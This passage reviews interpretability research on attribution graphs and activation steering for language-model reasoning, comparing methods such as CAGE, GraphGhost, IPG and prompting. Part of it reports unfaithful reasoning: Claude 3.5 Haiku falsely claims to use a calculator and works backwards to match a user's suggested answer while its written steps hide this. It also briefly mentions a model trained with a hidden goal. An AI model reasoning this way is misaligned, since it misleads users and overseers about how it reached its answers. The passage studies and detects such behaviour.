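In an invented example, a problem states that Ann has three boxes of four pens (sentence 1) and gives away five pens (sentence 2). The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Suppose the first step depends entirely on sentence 1, while the answer depends 60% on the first step, 30% on sentence 2 and 10% on sentence 1. A method that counts only direct influence gives sentence 1 a score of 0.1. CAGE gives it 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, because it also counts the influence that passes through the first step.

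Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. A good explanation should spread its scores over the sentences that matter, and by this measure CAGE improved on direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of score. In every comparison, the probability of the original response fell faster with CAGE's ranking than with the direct-influence ranking, so the indirect routes seem to contain useful information.

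Walker and Ewetz tested the finished graphs only by deleting sentences from the prompt. They didn't rewrite an intermediate step to check whether the answer changed as expected from the graph, or change any features inside the model. They describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. CAGE might help identify which sentence to edit, but not which feature to change. Because it drops negative influences, it would also miss a sentence that made the answer less likely.

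*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a similar method called AttriCoT. It splits a chain of thought into pieces and fits linear equations for how each piece's log probability depends on the pieces before it. By default, it fits these equations using experiments that leave out one piece at a time. Its scores matched the behaviour of four reasoning models better than alternative methods did. But leaving out one piece at a time can miss the influence of a fact that the model states twice, since either copy may be enough.

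### Joining the graphs for many tokens

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transcoder graphs and joins them together. It starts with the graph for the final answer token, finds the earlier tokens that contributed to that token, and makes a graph for each one the model wrote itself. It repeats this until it reaches the question. Each node in the merged graph is a token at a particular layer, such as "the" at layer 20, so the separate features are no longer visible. The whole process takes half an hour to three hours per problem on a single high-end GPU.

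Dai and colleagues also combine the graphs for many problems and rank the nodes, either by how many arrows enter them or with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. They test a node by "muting" it, which means setting the model's activity to zero at the node's layer wherever its token appears.

One of these interventions corrected an answer. In the problem, a drawer holds 7 crayons and a desk holds 6, and Sam puts 4 more crayons and 8 pairs of scissors on the desk. A small Qwen3 model added 7, 4 and 8 and answered that there were 19 crayons. After Dai and colleagues muted the full stop at layer 25, the model wrote "So", calculated 6 + 4 = 10 crayons on the desk, and answered 17.

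The graph ranked the full stop as important, but not as the cause of counting scissors as crayons, so there was no reason to expect this correction. Similar interventions had very different results. Muting "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese partway through a sentence, and muting it at layer 27 made the model repeat "the Sharper Information" over and over. Dai and colleagues don't say how often muting fixes a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong.

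They do measure how often muting one of the highest-ranked nodes changes the answer at all.

| Model | Nodes ranked 1–10 | Nodes ranked 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 25% |

So the ranking contains some information, though hardly any in the largest model. The experiment includes no comparison with random nodes. The top nodes are mostly spaces, punctuation and words like "the", and muting a token that appears thirty times does more damage than muting one that appears once. A fair control would mute equally common tokens that the graph ranks low.

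Graphs can also use units that cover more text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* builds graphs from features of whole conversation turns. In one conversation, the model's output broke down into repetition. The researchers traced the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and traced that feature to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety in earlier turns. When they instead combined ordinary token-level features over each turn, they found features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which don't explain the repetition. Larger units may therefore make long texts easier to trace, but averaging over a turn hides the word at which the reasoning changed direction.

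### When the written steps aren't the real ones

The methods so far look for mistakes in what a model writes, but sometimes the written steps don't describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing three chains of thought. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it used the square root of 64, which matches its written reasoning.

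In the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. The researchers think the model was guessing, but they can't rule out a calculation that the graph missed.

The third prompt added that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model used this to work backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing that the cosine was 0.8. In the written reasoning, the model appears to reach 4 from the cosine.

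The researchers tested this account by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and later features in the chain weakened as the graph predicted. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. When they did the same on the square root problem, the model got the correct answer every time, despite some second-guessing.

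This is good evidence that a graph can show where written reasoning departs from the real computation, and that changing features can weaken a hint's influence. It doesn't show that these changes can repair the reasoning. The correct cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), and the model can't calculate it once the hint is gone. The researchers also had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, and the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the hint, because it treats attention as fixed.

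Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. To save computation, they select a few tokens in each sentence where the model is uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. They then trace a small graph from the last of these tokens. A neural network turns the graphs into one sequence of vectors, which they compare with a second sequence representing the written sentences. They treat a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

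On questions about common misconceptions, this method agreed with human labels 78% of the time, compared with 68% for CRV and 61% for a language model acting as judge. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, which shows how quickly the memory needed for tracing grows with longer reasoning. Shen and colleagues only detect unfaithful reasoning and don't try to correct it. The vectors for the written sentences also come from the model's middle layer, so the comparison is less direct than it sounds. They trained the system to make the difference large for chains labelled unfaithful, so a large difference needn't mean that the text and the computation don't match.

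Hints can also have a more diffuse effect than in the cosine example. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to judge who was at fault in complicated personal disputes, with or without a suggestion that the author was. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model. Im and colleagues searched the responses for keywords and read them by hand, and found that the Gemma model acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses and the DeepSeek model in at least 113.

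Because sampled responses vary, Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to reproduce this difference by editing the model's activity at the middle layer, and checked which edits mattered. Many of those edits were at line breaks, indentation and punctuation, or in the wording of the question. When they replaced the original model's activity at those positions with activity from a run without the suggestion, its predictions moved towards what it would have written without the suggestion.

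These experiments suggest which tokens are worth graphing, although they don't use attribution graphs themselves. To find the influence of a suggestion in a chain of thought, the line break before a word like "wrong" or "therefore" may be a better place to look than the word itself, which is the more natural choice. Similarly, CRV's best results come from the last token of a step, after the calculation is finished, and Haiku's representations of planned rhymes were also found at a line break.

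## Do methods that use no graph steer reasoning as well?

Several methods that don't use an attribution graph can raise a model's scores on maths and science problems, usually by a few percentage points and with much less compute than graph-guided steering. But they mostly change how well or how long a model reasons in general, whereas graph-guided steering is meant to change one particular step. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same reasoning benchmark.

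### Features that respond to "perhaps" and "however"

Models trained to reason at length use words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" far more often than ordinary written solutions do. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used ten such words to choose features to amplify. Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and gave each of its 65,536 features a score:

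score = (share of activation near reasoning words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the fraction of all features' total activation that comes from the feature. H ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "perhaps" scores low. The researchers examined the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

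They steered by adding a feature's decoder vector, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation, while the model wrote its response. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by two to four points. They tested seven features further on MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME (an American maths competition) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The table shows how often the most common of four answers was right.

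| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% |
| Average of all seven | 59.1% | 94.4% | 51.9% |

Galichin and colleagues emphasise gains of 13.4, 2.2 and 4 points, which are the best results on each benchmark and come from different features. The average gains are 5.8, 1.2 and 1.9 points. The 13.4-point gain on AIME amounts to four problems. The team had also used MATH-500 to screen the features, so the gains on that benchmark are probably inflated.

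They also report that steering made the model's reasoning up to 20.5% longer on MATH-500. But steering the feature with the biggest gain on AIME made the model's responses slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the gains.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, chose features by comparing activations instead of using a list of words. They had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 maths problems, one in words and one in symbols. They ranked features by the difference in activation between the two solutions and steered with one from the top of the list. This ranking puts features for commas and sentence breaks near the bottom, because they are about equally active on both. In DeepSeek's Llama model, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 85.7% on 300 problems from GSM8K and from 78.6% to 83.4%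 on a second set. In the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, gains were mostly between one and three points, with none on the harder MATH problems.

These gains are also probably somewhat inflated, because Li, Wang and colleagues searched for good features and settings on the GSM8K subset, and the 100 problems came from the second test set. Accuracy peaked at a moderate steering strength, and at higher strengths the model began to write nonsense.

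They then calculated a steering direction directly from the model's activity on the two kinds of solution, without the autoencoder. On the DeepSeek model, steering with this direction matched steering with the feature on GSM8K, beat it on two other benchmarks and scored 0.4 points lower on the fourth. So the gains don't seem to require interpretable features or a graph of how they connect.

### A single direction for reasoning

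Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used an even simpler recipe. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning a question requires, as opposed to recall, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question. The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (average stream on reasoning questions) − (average stream on recall questions)

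Adding a multiple of r to the stream pushes the model towards its typical state on a reasoning question. Subtracting the stream's component along r removes whatever r represents.

The same direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages, in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A question's position along the direction had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's rating of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Coding problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle. Hong and colleagues report that adding the direction improved performance on reasoning tasks.

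The correlations show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of question, but not that it can answer them. *ChainSearch* (2026) similarly argues that directions for behaviours like reflection represent the behaviour rather than correctness, though they can indirectly improve accuracy. A model that reflects more will catch some of its mistakes but may also abandon right answers.

### Scoring components by the final answer

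In *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank a model's components by whether they help it reach the right answer. They object that existing methods either look for features that accompany certain words or measure only short-range effects, such as the effect on a single sum. In a long solution, a component may matter because it makes the model set up the right equation many tokens before the answer. They don't test attribution graphs, but each graph explains only one token, so the objection applies to graphs too.

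A practical difficulty is that a checker marks an answer right or wrong, so there is no slope to trace back through the model. Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG) gets around this with a technique from reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions, and each token gets an advantage, which is positive if the solution turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. The score of component i is

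IPG(i) = sum over tokens t of h(t, i) × ∫₀¹ E[g(t, i, α) × A(t)] dα

Here h(t, i) is the component's activation at token t, A(t) is the advantage, and E is the average over sampled solutions. The slope g(t, i, α) measures how fast the log probability of the token the model wrote changes with the component's activation, when the activity of the component's layer is scaled to a fraction α of its normal value. The integral averages this slope between zero and normal activity, which makes the estimate more reliable for large changes. The researchers then average the scores over a small set of problems and multiply the activations of the top components by a fixed factor.

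Suppose the model writes one right solution (A = 1) and one wrong one (A = −1), and a component has an activation of 2 at one token in each. If the slope is 0.3 in both, the contributions are 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel. If the slope is 0.3 in the right solution and 0.1 in the wrong one, the average is (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The score is therefore higher for components that distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Influence in an attribution graph doesn't measure this, which is probably why it was a poor guide for inserting new answers.

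The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in maths. The "neurons" are single numbers in the residual stream.

| Components changed | GSM8K, amplified | MATH-500, amplified | GPQA, amplified | GSM8K, set to zero | MATH-500, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 63.0% | 24.8% | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Random neurons | 82.9% | 63.2% | 26.8% | 79.2% | 59.8% |
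| Most active neurons | 82.6% | 63.4% | 25.8% | 67.8% | 39.8% |
| Features chosen by reasoning words | 83.3% | 64.0% | 25.8% | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| IPG neurons | 84.6% | 65.8% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| IPG autoencoder features | 84.8% | 66.0% | 35.4% | 81.7% | 28.8% |

Setting the IPG neurons to zero hurts performance far more than zeroing random or highly active ones, so the method clearly finds components that the model needs. Amplifying the IPG neurons has a much smaller effect, adding two to three points on the maths benchmarks. The gain on GPQA is larger, but the model starts at chance level for four options. AIME has too few problems to separate the methods. Amplifying the IPG neurons raised correct answers from three to six, but amplifying the most active neurons did the same, and amplifying random ones gave five.

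The features selected using reasoning words do poorly here, but the comparison may be unfair. Galichin and colleagues found that their reasoning features appear only in models trained to reason at length, and this Qwen model isn't one of them.

Neurons found in the Qwen model also improved accuracy when amplified in a related model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.0% on GSM8K and from 61.4% to 62.0% on MATH-500.

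IPG can also target reasoning length by using the number of tokens as the outcome. In the DeepSeek model, halving the selected neurons gave 2,777 tokens on average and 73.2% accuracy on GSM8K, while doubling them gave 1,795 tokens and 78.9%.

In one example, amplifying the IPG neurons corrected a reasoning step that nobody had identified beforehand or chosen a replacement for. The problem describes a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and asks how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. The unchanged model answered 12, when the owner only breaks even. With the neurons amplified, the model required the profit to be above zero and correctly answered 13.

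### The state of the art in late 2026

Newer methods also use right and wrong answers to decide what to change. *COMPASS* (2026) runs a model once over a set of graded problems and finds a few attention heads that push the first token of the response towards a correct answer. Steering these heads beat earlier steering methods on several maths benchmarks in three model families, and it worked on new datasets without refitting. It closed much, but not all, of the gap to written chain of thought while using far fewer tokens. The paper does not establish why these particular heads matter, which is the kind of thing an attribution graph is supposed to show.

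*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trains a steering vector together with the model during reinforcement learning. The paper tested four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on competition maths, measuring how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Applying the vector raised this rate by 3.7 to 4.7 points compared with running the same trained models without it. Because the vector comes from a full training run, steering an existing model this way takes a lot of compute.

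A more careful choice of components doesn't always add much. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its own selection method gave Gemma-2-9B an average accuracy of 84.0% on commonsense and maths questions. Choosing the activations that differ most between contrasting examples gave 83.1%, and random selection gave 79.1%. A graph-based selection method would have to beat the simple contrast as well as random selection.

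### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature can respond strongly to a concept without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which describe what the model has read, from output features, which affect what it writes. Strongly amplifying an input feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the word "primary". They measure a feature's effect by amplifying it on a neutral prompt, which takes one forward pass and no data about the concept. Steering with features that scored well worked better and produced more fluent text.

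This takes less work than finding output features with a graph. It might also have shown in advance that the city features were a poor choice for the swaps between state capitals.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) got still better results in three models by choosing features based on how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. But even with a good ranking, the top features don't reliably make the best combination. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of a ranked list and replaced the other half with random features from a wider range of ranks. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original list.

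### Is it easier just to ask?

The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it what to do in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other methods of getting two Gemma-2 models to include a given concept in their answers. A language model rated each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

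| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best of three methods) | 0.741 |
| A steering direction trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Autoencoder features did worse than the kind of direction that Hong and colleagues use, and much worse than a written request. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to poor labels. They labeled the features with automatically generated descriptions, which often concern single words and miss more abstract concepts.

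*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested that explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching their activity to the tags on users' posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, features in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored around 0.6 on this model. Adding the output test made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the better labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than in products.

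AxBench measures whether a concept appears in the text, not whether the model reasons correctly, and methods can rank differently on reasoning tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge whether arguments were logically valid, regardless of their content. Prompting the models to reason step by step scored 12–64% lower than steering, in relative terms. Fine-tuning ranged from 7% below steering to 7% above it. Prompting therefore isn't always the best method, but an experiment on steering reasoning should include it.

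### What the graph costs

Anthropic's researchers estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. For Gemma-2-9B, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. The estimated training time is about 18 times as long for a model between four and five times as large.

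But a transcoder has to be trained only once for each model, and the open models that Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list as supported by the tracing library already have one.

Each new graph takes time to read. The blog post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. If only a quarter of graphs give satisfying insight, as Anthropic's researchers found with Claude 3.5 Haiku, that comes to about eight hours per useful graph. At two hours each, reading a graph for every token of a 500-token chain of thought would take 1,000 hours. Automatic labelling can greatly reduce this time, but someone still has to check the labels.

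The simpler methods need different amounts of preparation. Prompting needs none, and a difference between averages needs two sets of questions and one forward pass per question. IPG needs sampled solutions, a way to grade them and many backward passes, but it needs no training when it uses neurons. To choose features by reasoning words, Galichin and colleagues had to train an autoencoder on a billion tokens and interpret 200 features by hand. Once a direction or set of components is ready, though, people can apply it to any number of problems.

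### What a graph could add

Using a graph might be worth the extra effort when someone wants to change a specific step, such as replacing Texas with California. Making a model reflect more won't do that. But graph-free methods could attempt it too. Someone could write "Suppose that Dallas is in California" in the prompt, or subtract the model's average activity on prompts about Texan cities from its average on prompts about Californian cities and add the difference to the stream. The large experiment on state capitals included neither method as a control.

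A graph also makes predictions that can turn out wrong, which helps to reveal when an intervention works for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem from a method that uses no graph. They built a steering direction from questions about social norms, with answers labelled A, B and C, and then changed which label went with which answer. The direction mostly kept promoting the old label instead of the answer it had originally gone with. Tests using only the original labels would have made it seem that the direction steered the model's judgement.

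A graph might have exposed this by showing features for "say B" where the researchers expected features for a judgement, but they found the problem by relabelling the answers, which took less work. A graph's labels can also mislead. *ADAG* steered groups of units involved in a request for unsafe advice about pills. Removing a group labelled as deflecting to medication safety made the unsafe advice less common, the opposite of what the label suggests.

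The third possible advantage is foreseeing side effects. The arrows out of a feature show what else it affects, so someone could choose a feature with fewer unwanted connections. The evidence for this comes from image generators. The features that *DifFRACT* chose with a graph usually destroyed fewer objects than features chosen by co-activation, but they still destroyed about a third of the objects in one of the three models. For language models, the steering graph in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how a change spreads, but only towards an outcome that the researchers have chosen, so it wouldn't reveal a side effect they hadn't thought to look for.

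As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare graph-guided steering with prompting, a simple direction or IPG on a reasoning benchmark. CircuitSteer's comparisons with graph-free methods weren't about reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their corrections of arithmetic steps with anything.

No AI laboratory appears to have published a 2026 audit of one of its models in which an attribution graph led to an intervention. The closest case is still Anthropic's 2025 experiment on a model trained to have a hidden goal. Barez and colleagues think it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
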